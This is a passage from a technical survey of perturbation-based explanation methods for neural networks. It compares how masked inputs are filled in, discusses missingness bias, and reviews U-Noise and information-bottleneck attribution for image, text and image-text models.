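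Gaussian noise can be matched to an image by drawing each noise pixel from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the image's pixels. This preserves the overall brightness and contrast, so the network doesn't react merely because the picture has become darker. But the average colour may be evidence (a mostly blue picture is more likely to show a ship than a deer), and matched noise doesn't remove it. A common variant, adding a little noise to the original pixels, removes even less information. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that partial corruption measures only local sensitivity. For example, a network may depend on an animal's whiskers even if it tolerates slight noise in them.

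### Pieces of real examples

Bootstrapped noise has the right colours, textures and edges because it comes from real examples. If the mask replaces everything, the corrupted input is a real example. Bootstrapped noise also makes the test harder, because the kept part has to outweigh evidence for other classes, not just an empty background.

However, even if the noise resembles real inputs, the target network receives a mixture that may not. The mixture might join half a dog to half a lorry, and a mask value of 0.5 everywhere superimposes the two images. Some draws also put back what the mask removed. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, one draw in ten belongs to the original class. Anything that looks the same in every training image, such as a camera's date stamp in the corner, is replaced by itself and so seems irrelevant.

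### Content from a generative model

A generative model can fill the gap with something that fits its surroundings. Chang and colleagues use an existing network trained to repair holes in photographs. Each step draws an on/off mask using a separate probability for each pixel. The repair network fills in the missing pixels, and the classifier scores the result. Gradient training then adjusts the probabilities. One image takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

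They compared six ways of replacing the removed pixels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet as the classifier and two measures for which lower is better. For the localisation error, they drew a box around the kept pixels and counted a mistake if it overlapped too little with a box drawn by a person. For the Saliency Metric, they cropped the image to the same kind of box and gave a better score to a small crop that the classifier still labelled correctly.

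| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a simpler generative model) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Repair network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The repair network did worst at matching the box drawn around the whole object and best on the Saliency Metric. Chang and colleagues reply that a small sufficient part need not fill the box, which seems right. But the Saliency Metric favours small regions by design, so the network's good score isn't conclusive either. In a more direct test, they removed random pixels from 1,000 images, filled them in, and measured the probability of the original class. Both generative models preserved that probability better than the mean colour, blur or random colours.

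Balasubramanian and Feizi object that if the mask removes a dog's snout, a generative model may fill the gap with a new one. The snout then looks unnecessary, although the classifier might not have recognized the dog without it. The mask is good evidence that the rest of the picture implied a snout, but not that the classifier ignores snouts. Results also depend on how well the generative model handles the kind of image being explained, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

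A repair network also needs each pixel marked as either present or missing, but a noise mask can give a pixel a fractional value such as 0.4. Chang and colleagues rounded Fong and Vedaldi's fractional masks at several thresholds before filling in the missing pixels. On 1,000 images, the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2%, depending on the threshold. It is therefore better to train binary masks from the start when using generative replacement.

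### When replacement changes the subject

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the replacement rather than the loss of information. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more patches. The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so can't accept one with missing pixels. As patches disappeared, its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image gone, the predictions had little to do with the original subject. They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

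Replacing parts of the input with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results to using black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Jain and colleagues did not test bootstrapped noise, so how much it would help is unknown.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular explanation method, switches regions of an image on and off at random and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would.

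They also trained masks with Fong and Vedaldi's method, on a grid of 14 by 14 patches with black as the replacement. Blacking out the patches that these masks ranked highest flipped the prediction no faster than blacking out random ones. Even a perfect mask might have failed this test, because black patches flip this network's predictions wherever they are.

The direction of a noise mask's error depends on the objective. The LAN objective tries to preserve the output, so if scattered noise pushes the classifier towards "crossword", the mask has to keep extra pixels to counteract it, and the important region comes out too large. With a deletion objective, the same distortion can lower the score without the mask covering the real evidence. The error may also differ between classes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant regions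 of medical images pushes predictions towards "healthy" even while the tumour stays visible. With such a classifier, a healthy scan would seem to need almost none of its pixels, and a scan with a tumour would seem to need too many. The paper proposes a calibration step, MCal, to correct the shift in predictions.

Vision transformers offer a way around the problem because one can delete patches of an image instead of painting over them. These models turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position, and their later layers accept any number of tokens. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens in ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50, the model mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Blacking out pixels on ViT-S worked less well than deleting tokens, but far better than on ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations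 in Vision Transformers* (2025) also prefers deleting tokens to masking pixels for this reason.

Each part of the input is either deleted or kept, but ordinary gradient training needs fractional mask values, so Jain and colleagues couldn't use deletion for their learned masks. Sampling on/off masks from trainable probabilities, as Chang and colleagues do for images, would avoid this problem.

### Colour, shape and layer masking

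Balasubramanian and Feizi separate the effect of a mask's colour from that of its shape. They use outlines drawn by people to remove the main object from photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The network may still recognise sunglasses from a hole of that shape. To measure this effect, they cut the mask into quarters and swap them across the image, which keeps the masked area the same but breaks up the shape. This leaves the object partly visible, which should raise accuracy. If accuracy rises only a little, the network was probably recognising the object from the original outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with their own method.

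Colour also misled the network in particular cases. With black as the replacement, the network often labelled pictures of prairie grouse as "black grouse", and it took bee-eaters, which are small colourful birds, for kites or vultures. One error hides the effect of removing an object and the other exaggerates it. (A trained mask network can also learn to send the answer through the mask's shape, a fault called label leakage.)

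Layer masking runs a convolutional network only on the visible part of the image. Before applying each filter, it fills a narrow strip just inside the hidden region with the average of the neighbouring visible values to avoid creating a sharp edge. It discards every output that depends only on hidden pixels and passes an updated mask to the next layer. The final averaging step includes only visible positions.

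The next table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet as the removed share of patches goes from none to all.

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Removing the most important patches first should harm the model's predictions most. But when the removed patches are filled with black or grey, removing patches at random does more harm. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the scattered squares resemble a maze or crossword. Important patches tend to sit together and don't form such a pattern. With layer masking, removing important patches first does more harm than random removal, as expected, which is better evidence for the method than its higher accuracy alone.

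Layer masking also improved LIME. Removing the twenty regions that LIME ranked highest reduced accuracy to 0.334 when LIME used layer masking, compared with 0.609 when it used grey and 0.701 when it used black. A larger drop means LIME had identified more of what the network needed. The removed regions were replaced with grey in all three cases, so the comparison did not favour layer masking.

Training a network on images with grey patches is a partial alternative. It makes the network robust to grey, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that such a network still relied on the mask's shape for classes like sunglasses. Layer masking is also limited because, unlike a LAN, it requires an on/off mask and access to every layer.

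### Replacing words

Text seems easier, because one can delete a word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested whether language classifiers take deletion in their stride. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time, on two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared the loss of accuracy for five kinds of replacement:

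- blocking the model's attention to the token;
- putting in the special mask token that the model knows from its original training;
- cutting the token out and closing the gap;
- setting the token's vector to zero;
- averaging over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. By this measure, blocking attention and using the mask token did best. On film reviews, setting BERT's vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it gives the most natural text. The measure may be at fault, since a natural replacement can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning, for example by turning "a dull film" into "a great film".

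If a network changes its answer when black squares cover a dog, that is a fact about the network, so unfamiliar inputs aren't obviously a problem. Hase and colleagues accept this, but argue that the explanation then differs from what people expect. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and explains it by replacing words with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token alone, which never occurred in training. The random starting weights and other accidents largely determine that output, while readers assume that the explanation reflects what the classifier learned from data.

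Their solution is to also train the classifier on incomplete inputs, by adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. It also changed the explanations. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search on the ordinary BERT models found small sets of words that preserved the model's full confidence. On the retrained models, confidence fell by about 15 points even with the best sets the search found. Some of the words were apparently sufficient for the ordinary models only because those models behaved oddly on fragments. However, this method requires training the target network, and it doesn't explain a network already in use.

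In larger language models, the choice of replacement affects which internal components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies a method that runs a model three times. The first run uses a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses a corrupted prompt, made either by adding strong Gaussian noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" or by swapping in "Colosseum". The third repeats the second but restores one component's values from the first run, and if the answer "Paris" comes back, that component matters.

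When GPT-2 XL was tested on 145 pairs of factual prompts, the noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from swapping words, which hardly stood out. A second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Here noise and swapping identified different sets of attention heads, the units that move information between words.

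Zhang and Nanda then looked at the heads that copy the right name into the answer. On normal prompts, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to that name. Swapping preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, but noise split the attention between them, 0.26 and 0.21. So the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend swapping words where possible, but call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise.

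Swapping also narrows what the explanation covers. "Colosseum" is another famous landmark, so any part of the model that only detects landmarks works as before and looks unimportant. Bootstrapped noise has a similar effect on images when all the training examples share a feature.

### A rule for choosing, and a second mask

A good replacement could plausibly have appeared in the same place, and it differs from the original in the feature being tested. For example, testing whether a tank detector uses clouds requires noise that sometimes contains a clear sky. Noise bootstrapped from Grimm and colleagues' tank dataset sometimes contains one, because the pictures without tanks have no clouds. Blurring the clouds would instead leave pale smudges in their place.

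Bootstrapped noise is a sensible default for photographs with a fractional mask. A constant works when it represents real absence and the explanation doesn't need to cover absent parts. If an on/off mask is acceptable, deleting tokens works well for vision transformers, as does layer masking for convolutional networks whose layers are accessible. Generative filling is worth the effort when a good model exists for that kind of image. For language models, the first thing to try is swapping in a word of the same kind.

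Whichever kind of noise is used, one should learn the mask again with a second kind that has a different weakness. Black followed by grey is a poor pair because both produce the crossword effect, and bootstrapped noise followed by blur is better. The same β can give masks of very different sizes under the two kinds of noise, so β should be adjusted until both masks replace about the same share of the input.

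The comparison needs a baseline, because two runs with the same noise can differ when several parts of the input are each sufficient. For example, if each mask marks its 20 most important patches out of 196, two random selections would share about two. If two runs with bootstrapped noise share 15 patches, and a run with bootstrapped noise shares 14 with a run that used blur, switching to blur made little difference. If the second figure is 5, much of the mask's shape depends on the noise.

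A check that takes less computation is to round the first mask to zeros and ones and measure how much the output changes under the second noise, without any new training. If the output stays about the same, the kept part is sufficient under both kinds of noise. If it doesn't, the patches where the two masks disagree are worth examining, starting with those whose original values are close to one of the replacements.

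## Learning how much noise each part of the input tolerates

A method can also add noise to the original values instead of replacing them, and train a network to learn how strong the noise can be at each point. *U-Noise* (Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that outlines the pancreas in CT scans. A small mask network sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise at every pixel, and the network being explained must still find the pancreas in the noisy scan. Pixels that tolerate strong noise count as unimportant.

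The target network segments the scan, labeling every pixel as pancreas or not. Its output already shows where it predicts the pancreas to be, so a mask is mainly useful for finding what else in the scan helps the network locate it.

### The U-Noise experiment

The mask network gives each pixel a number $B$ between 0 and 1, which the program rescales to a noise level between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. A high $B$ marks an irrelevant pixel, as in a noise mask. The noise is added to the pixel's original value, so $B$ isn't the share of the pixel that noise replaces, and how well the noise hides the original value depends on $\sigma_{\max}$.

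Koker and colleagues print the noisy pixel as

$$x' = x + B(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})\,\epsilon+\sigma_{\min}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Their text describes $\sigma_{\min}$ as the smallest scale of the noise, but the formula doesn't multiply it by $\epsilon$, so it only shifts every pixel by the same amount. A formula that fits the text is $x' = x + (\sigma_{\min}+B(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}))\,\epsilon$. The printed algorithm has the same slip. It also adds the gradient of the loss to the weights, although minimising a loss requires subtracting it.

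The loss is

$$-\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid y)-\lambda\log B$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the target network's outline on the noisy scan, $\hat{y}$, and the outline in the dataset, $y$. The second rewards noise, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off, much as β does in the LAN objective. The U-Noise loss compares the noisy output with the correct outline, whereas the LAN objective compares it with the network's original output. If the network misses half the pancreas on the clean scan, the U-Noise loss favours noise that happens to correct the error.

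The target network is a U-Net with 34 million weights. A U-Net is a common design that condenses an image and then expands it back to full resolution. The mask networks are smaller U-Nets with about 10,000, 130,000 and 537,000 weights.

Koker and colleagues compared the largest U-Noise model with two other methods on randomly chosen scans. One was occlusion with a 15-by-15-pixel window, and the other was Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a hidden layer by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. U-Noise gave the highest importance to the pancreas, followed by the borders of nearby organs and the outer edge of the body. Koker and colleagues found the other methods' maps hard to interpret, but they compared the maps only by eye.

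Koker and colleagues also tested U-Noise numerically, by blacking out the pixels it ranked as least important and measuring the Dice coefficient, an overlap score that is 1 for a perfect outline. The score hardly fell while at least 90% of the image was visible, then fell steadily. They conclude that the network needs context from much of the scan, but some of the drop may instead come from the black pixels, which differ from the noise used in training. They also say, wrongly, that other methods don't allow a test like this. One can rank pixels by Grad-CAM or occlusion and black them out in the same way, and that comparison would have been better evidence than the pictures.

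Larger mask networks did worse unless they started from weights already trained to find the pancreas. Koker and colleagues suggest that a large mask network has difficulty learning where the pancreas is and how to rank pixels at the same time. If so, some of the importance assigned to the pancreas may reflect what the mask network has learned about anatomy rather than what the target network uses.

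U-Noise is fast after training, as their measurements on one graphics card show.

| Method | Time per image | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| U-Noise, largest version | 0.0031 s | 4 h 56 min 30 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 s | none |
| Occlusion | 201.37 s | none |

The training pays for itself after 89 images compared with occlusion, but only after about 415,000 compared with Grad-CAM.

### What the logarithm changes

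The linear network used earlier to solve the LAN objective also shows what the logarithm does. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input with weight $w$ gives an expected squared output change of $w^2\sigma^2$, so each input has the loss

$$w^2\sigma^2-\lambda\log\sigma$$

The derivative, $2w^2\sigma-\lambda/\sigma$, is zero at $\sigma^2=\lambda/(2w^2)$. The tolerated noise is therefore proportional to $1/|w|$, so an input with twice the weight tolerates half the noise. Under the LAN's linear reward, it would tolerate a quarter.

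The next table compares the two, with $\sigma$ capped at 1. The columns use the same scale because, in this example, replacing a share of 0.5 has the same effect as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Weight of the input | Linear reward, β = 1 | Linear reward, β = 4 | Logarithmic reward, λ = 0.125 | Logarithmic reward, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
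| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithmic reward depends on ratios, so raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases it as much as raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1. As a result, even important inputs receive some noise. The linear reward increases by the same amount for every equal step in $\sigma$, which leaves important inputs nearly untouched and leads to full replacement of unimportant ones.

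The two rewards also distribute the permitted output change differently across inputs. With the logarithm, every input whose noise is below the cap contributes $\lambda/2$, whatever its weight. With the linear reward at β = 1, the input with weight 0.5 contributes 16 times as much as the one with weight 2. The linear reward is better for dividing an input into kept and replaced parts, and the logarithm is better for grading sensitivity.

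In a linear network, a learned noise scale $\sigma$ adds no information to a gradient map, because $1/\sigma$ is proportional to $|w|$, the size of the gradient. It can add information only where the noise is strong enough to make the network's response nonlinear.

### Noise on words

Two years before U-Noise, *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the same logarithm for language models and justified it using entropy, which measures how spread out a random quantity is. The entropy of Gaussian noise on a word vector of $K$ numbers is $K\log\sigma$ plus a constant. Rewarding $\log\sigma$ therefore amounts to looking for the widest range of inputs that leave the network in nearly the same state.

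That state, $s$, is the output of a hidden layer rather than the final answer. With $\Phi$ for the part of the network up to that layer, $\tilde{x}$ for the noisy sentence and $\sigma_S^2$ for the usual variance of the hidden state, the loss is

$$\sum_i(-\log\sigma_i)+\frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\Phi(\tilde{x})-s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right]$$

Each word gets one $\sigma_i$. In the sentence "It is very funny!", Guan and colleagues expect "It" to tolerate a lot of noise and "funny" very little.

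The first test used a network that reverses strings made from the letters a to d. After the network produced each letter, the noise levels showed that its last hidden layer mainly encoded the letters just produced and the matching part of the input, as one would expect for this task. Gradients showed this pattern less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, didn't show a clear pattern.

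Measuring every layer shows where a network discards each word. On one sentence from a film review, the language model BERT lost words like "to" and "it" in its early layers and "enough" near the end, while it kept "charm" and "memorable". An LSTM, an older design that reads words in order, kept the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". BERT was 93% accurate on this dataset, and the LSTM was 85% accurate. Guan and colleagues link this gap to the words each model kept, which is plausible, but BERT had also been pretrained on other text and the LSTM had not.

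Another experiment compared transformers trained with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With the strongest penalty, the last layer encoded only the word "rare". When the penalty was halved, the layer also encoded "charm". In practice, the noise levels can indicate that the penalty is too strong and that the model is discarding words it needs.

Values of $\sigma$ may not be directly comparable between models because they depend on the scale of the word vectors. If one model has word vectors twice as long as another's but weights half as large, it computes the same function and tolerates twice the noise. Dividing $\sigma$ by the typical spread of each model's word vectors would correct for this. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) adds that the measure doesn't indicate which class a word supports or capture relationships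 between words, such as the one between "not" and "good".

### Importance in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, avoid the problem of scale by giving the noise the same mean and variance as the feature it disturbs. They choose a hidden layer of an image classifier and mix each of its values, $R$, with noise. With their mask converted to a noise mask $a$, the mixture is

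$$Z=(1-a)R+a\epsilon$$

This is the LAN formula applied to a hidden layer, with a different penalty. Schulz and colleagues minimise the classification loss plus β times the amount of information that passes through the layer, following the information bottleneck principle. They measure the information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

To see how a mask value turns into bits, take a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep a share $k=1-a$ of it. The signal that remains has variance $k^2$, and the noise has variance $(1-k)^2$. A standard result for Gaussian signals then gives the information that passes as

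$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{k^2}{(1-k)^2}\right)$$

| Share kept | Noise mask | Bits that pass | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The last column shows the result of Schulz and colleagues' formula for the same feature. Computing the exact amount of information would require the distribution of the mixture over all possible images, so they compare the mixture with pure noise instead, which can only overestimate the information. Averaged over the feature's values, the bound is $a^2-a-\ln a$ nats (divide by $\ln 2$ for bits). Minimising it therefore rewards $\ln a$, as U-Noise does, but two extra terms weaken the reward as $a$ approaches 1.

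The score for an individual image also depends on how unusual the feature's value is. With half the feature kept, a value at the mean scores 0.46 bits and a value three standard deviations from the mean scores 2.08.

Fitting a mask takes ten steps of Adam. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so the network runs a hundred times in total. The mask initially keeps 99.3% of every feature. Schulz and colleagues blur the mask during training because it otherwise develops a grid pattern, caused by convolutional networks skipping positions. To make a picture, they add up the bits of information over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

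Schulz and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box drawn around the object covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the $n$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. On ResNet-50, their method scored 0.620, compared with 0.468 for the best older method and 0.167 for random rankings. On VGG-16, it scored 0.593 against 0.441. These margins are large, but a network can use evidence outside the box. A second test, which removes image tiles in order of importance, gave much smaller margins on ResNet-50, even though they had used it to tune their settings.

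### What zero bits guarantees

A region's score is an upper bound on how much of its information passes the layer, so if the score is zero, none does. If the classifier still gives the right answer, it doesn't need that region. Schulz and colleagues say this guarantee distinguishes their method from others that highlight, for example, the tracks in a picture of a train. But any noise mask gives the same guarantee wherever it equals 1, because none of the original is left there.

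Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use the region's information when there is no noise, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the network ignores the region. They also acknowledge that the method may discard some of the evidence in pictures with several objects, just as a mask discards one pixel of the two-pixel detector.

The guarantee also applies only to a score of exactly zero, although the abstract extends it to scores "close to zero". A trained mask never reaches zero, because a sigmoid function produces its values. Small scores can add up to a lot of information. The ResNet-50 layer used in the paper has about 400,000 values, so 0.001 bits in each would allow up to 400 bits in total, and ten bits are enough to identify one of a thousand classes. As with any mask that contains fractions, one should round it and run the classifier again.

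The region is in a hidden layer, where each position depends on a patch of the image. A pixel's information may already have spread to neighbouring positions that the mask keeps, so a dark area on the enlarged map doesn't prove that the pixels beneath it are unnecessary.

### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

The estimate in bits becomes less accurate as the bottleneck moves closer to the input, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of putting it on the input itself. The estimate adds up the bits of all features as if they were independent, but neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other. Suppose 100 pixels all have the same value, and the mask keeps half of each. The estimate is 0.5 bits per pixel, or 50 bits in total, but together the pixels pass only $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 101$, or about 3.3 bits, because they are 100 noisy readings of one number.

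Such an inflated penalty makes the optimisation remove too much information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a picture of a broom. As the bottleneck moves towards the input of VGG-16, the information spreads evenly over the image and the broom disappears from the map.

Their method, InputIBA, works in three steps.

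1. Fit a bottleneck in a deep layer, where the estimate is more accurate.
2. Train a small generative model to find a mask on the pixels that produces the same distribution of values in that deep layer.
3. Fit a second mask on the pixels, with the first pixel mask as the reference for measuring information.

The third step changes the penalty for keeping a pixel. According to their formula, a pixel that the first pixel mask keeps in full has no penalty, and one that it replaces in full has the same penalty as in Schulz and colleagues' method. This avoids penalizing the same information a hundred times. However, the reference now depends on the image being explained, so the original proof of an upper bound doesn't apply directly, and the scores are harder to interpret as bits.

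On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each map's importance lies inside the object's bounding box, over a range of thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, the hidden-layer bottleneck 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. Part of InputIBA's lead comes from its sharper maps, since the other two methods enlarge a coarse grid. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, scored 0.421, even though Schulz and colleagues had found that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace many of the network's weights. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the network does.

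InputIBA takes 24 seconds per image, but it works for more kinds of network. In an LSTM that classifies film reviews, each hidden state mixes the current word with earlier ones. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the hidden-layer bottleneck gave high importance to every word, whereas InputIBA picked out relevant ones.

### Bottlenecks for transformers

The bottleneck also works inside text transformers. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) reports better results with it than with LIME or integrated gradients on four datasets. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input grows from a blank baseline to its full value.

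A single layer gives an incomplete account of a deep network, since a part that is not needed in layer 9 may have mattered in layer 5. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, therefore restrict information in several layers at once. Their supplement lists layers 4 to 12 for the smaller of two model sizes and 8 to 24 for the larger. They claim that the discarded activations are unnecessary in all of these layers. This claim is stronger than Schulz and colleagues' guarantee, but it still concerns what is sufficient.

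*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) builds bottlenecks into a vision transformer during training to limit what the attention mechanism can pass between patches. The amounts of information then describe how the network normally operates, without noise that was absent from its training. But this approach can't explain a network already trained without bottlenecks.

### Explaining matches between images and text

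CLIP, an image-text model, turns a picture and a caption into two vectors and uses the angle between them to measure how well they match. Because there is no class label, a mask has to preserve this match instead. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced a bottleneck that does this, called M2IB, and two later methods try to improve on it.

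Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) raise three main objections to M2IB in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*: random noise makes the result vary between runs, β strongly affects the result, and the scores can't be negative. In a picture of a dog and a cat, M2IB highlights the cat's face even when the caption is about the dog.

Their method, NIB, multiplies all the values in a hidden layer by one number $\lambda$, which goes from 0 to 1, and shrinks the noise to nothing. The score of a feature is its contribution to the match, added up along the way:

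$$A(z_i)=\sum_c\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\text{match}}{\partial\tilde{z}_{ic}}\,z_{ic}\,d\lambda$$

Here $i$ is a position and $c$ a channel. This removes the randomness and allows negative scores, but it is essentially integrated gradients on a hidden layer with a baseline of zero. It doesn't learn a noise level, and it probably no longer restricts information. For a standardised Gaussian feature, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ lets through $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\lambda^2/\sigma^2)$ bits. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, this amount grows without limit for every $\lambda$ above zero, because a later layer can undo the scaling exactly.

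NIB still did well in Zhu and colleagues' tests. "Confidence drop" measures how much the match weakens when only the important parts remain, so lower is better. On ImageNet, NIB had a drop of 0.90 for images, compared with 1.16 for M2IB, and 0.42 for text, compared with 2.60. It also processed 2.4 images per second, compared with 0.8 for M2IB. But the choice of layer matters almost as much as β did before. Using layer 3 instead of layer 9 raises the text drop to 2.37. On a dataset of web captions, computing the integral with 20 steps instead of 5 raised the text drop from 0.21 to 0.47. Using more steps should follow the theory more closely, so the low scores don't clearly support it.

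Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, address a different fault of earlier methods, which highlight something even when the caption doesn't describe the picture at all. They call this a forced explanation. In their method, a mask sets where the noise goes and a small extra network sets its strength, $\sigma$, for each image-text pair. The loss divides the mismatch between picture and caption by $\sigma^2$, so an unreliable pair has less influence on the mask. A term in $\log\sigma^2$ keeps the noise from growing without limit.

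The logarithm here has the opposite sign to the one in U-Noise. Taken alone, these two terms are smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared mismatch. The learned noise level therefore measures how badly the caption fits, rather than how much noise the network tolerates. Huang and colleagues checked this with rewritten captions that were correct but harder to match. The noise level for these captions fell with further training, but it stayed high for captions with errors.

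The researchers tested the maps on pictures with known object positions, measuring the overlap between map and object as a percentage of the area the two cover together. Some captions were correct, and others were deliberately mismatched in one of two ways.

| Caption | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Selective bias | 11.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Perturbation bias | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

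TIB did best in every row, although an overlap of 16% is still low. A map also scores well for finding the object when the caption is faulty, so the test doesn't measure whether the map fades when picture and caption have nothing in common. Huang and colleagues address that with example pictures.

Huang and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. Both groups measured the text confidence drop, where lower is better, on Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with captions. Zhu and colleagues found 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB, while Huang and colleagues found 1.13 for NIB, 0.90 for M2IB and 1.10 for TIB. M2IB, the oldest of the three methods, did much worse than NIB in the first paper but better than both newer methods in the second. Different samples or settings may explain the reversal, but it won't be clear which method explains captions best until somebody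 reruns all three under the same conditions.

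## Training one mask per input or one network for all inputs

A program can optimise a noise mask from scratch for each input, or it can train a mask network once and get a mask for any input in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, Grimm and colleagues spent 10,000 steps on each per-input mask and 250,000 steps on the mask network, so training the network took as many steps as optimising masks for 25 images. The comparison is rough, because one step of the network's training may process many images, but separate masks for all 10,000 test images would take 100 million steps.

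Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics card in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022). Their mask network, the Explainer, took up to 12 hours to train for VOC-2007, a set of photographs with objects from twenty classes. The table gives the times for 210 images with VGG-16 as the target network. The last column is the 12 hours divided by the time the Explainer saves per image.

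| Method | How it makes a mask | Time for 210 images | Images until training pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations (Fong and colleagues) | optimises each mask | 5 h 57 min 16 s | about 420 |
| iGOS++ | optimises each mask | 2 h 57 min 15 s | about 850 |
| RISE | averages many random masks | 1 h 15 min 29 s | about 2,000 |
| Grad-CAM | one backward pass | 11 s | a few million |
| Explainer | one pass of the mask network | 8 s | – |

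A mask network is also specific to one target network and one dataset, so anyone who retrains the target must retrain the mask network.

### Class-typical masks on CIFAR-10

The mask network of Grimm and colleagues marked features typical of the class as important, such as tail feathers for birds and hulls and masts for ships. Its masks for horses and deer were almost the same around the legs but differed around the head and antlers. Grimm and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier has learned a canonical picture of each class. But they write that these masks follow the target network's output closely and respond less to the particular image. They add that per-input masks show the same class features and follow the subject better. Both observations come from looking at examples rather than from a measurement.

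The comparison is also uneven because the per-input masks used a much higher β. This made the kept region smaller, which could by itself make a mask look more closely fitted to the subject.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that optimising one mask is easier than learning to map every image to its mask. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, although they propose this only for their news articles. Their mask network is fully connected, so what it learns about a mast in one position doesn't carry over to other positions. Its last hidden layer has 500 units, so every mask, before the final sigmoid, is a weighted sum of the same 500 patterns plus a constant. That still allows a lot of variety in 1,024 pixels, so the network could probably produce more detailed masks than it learned to.

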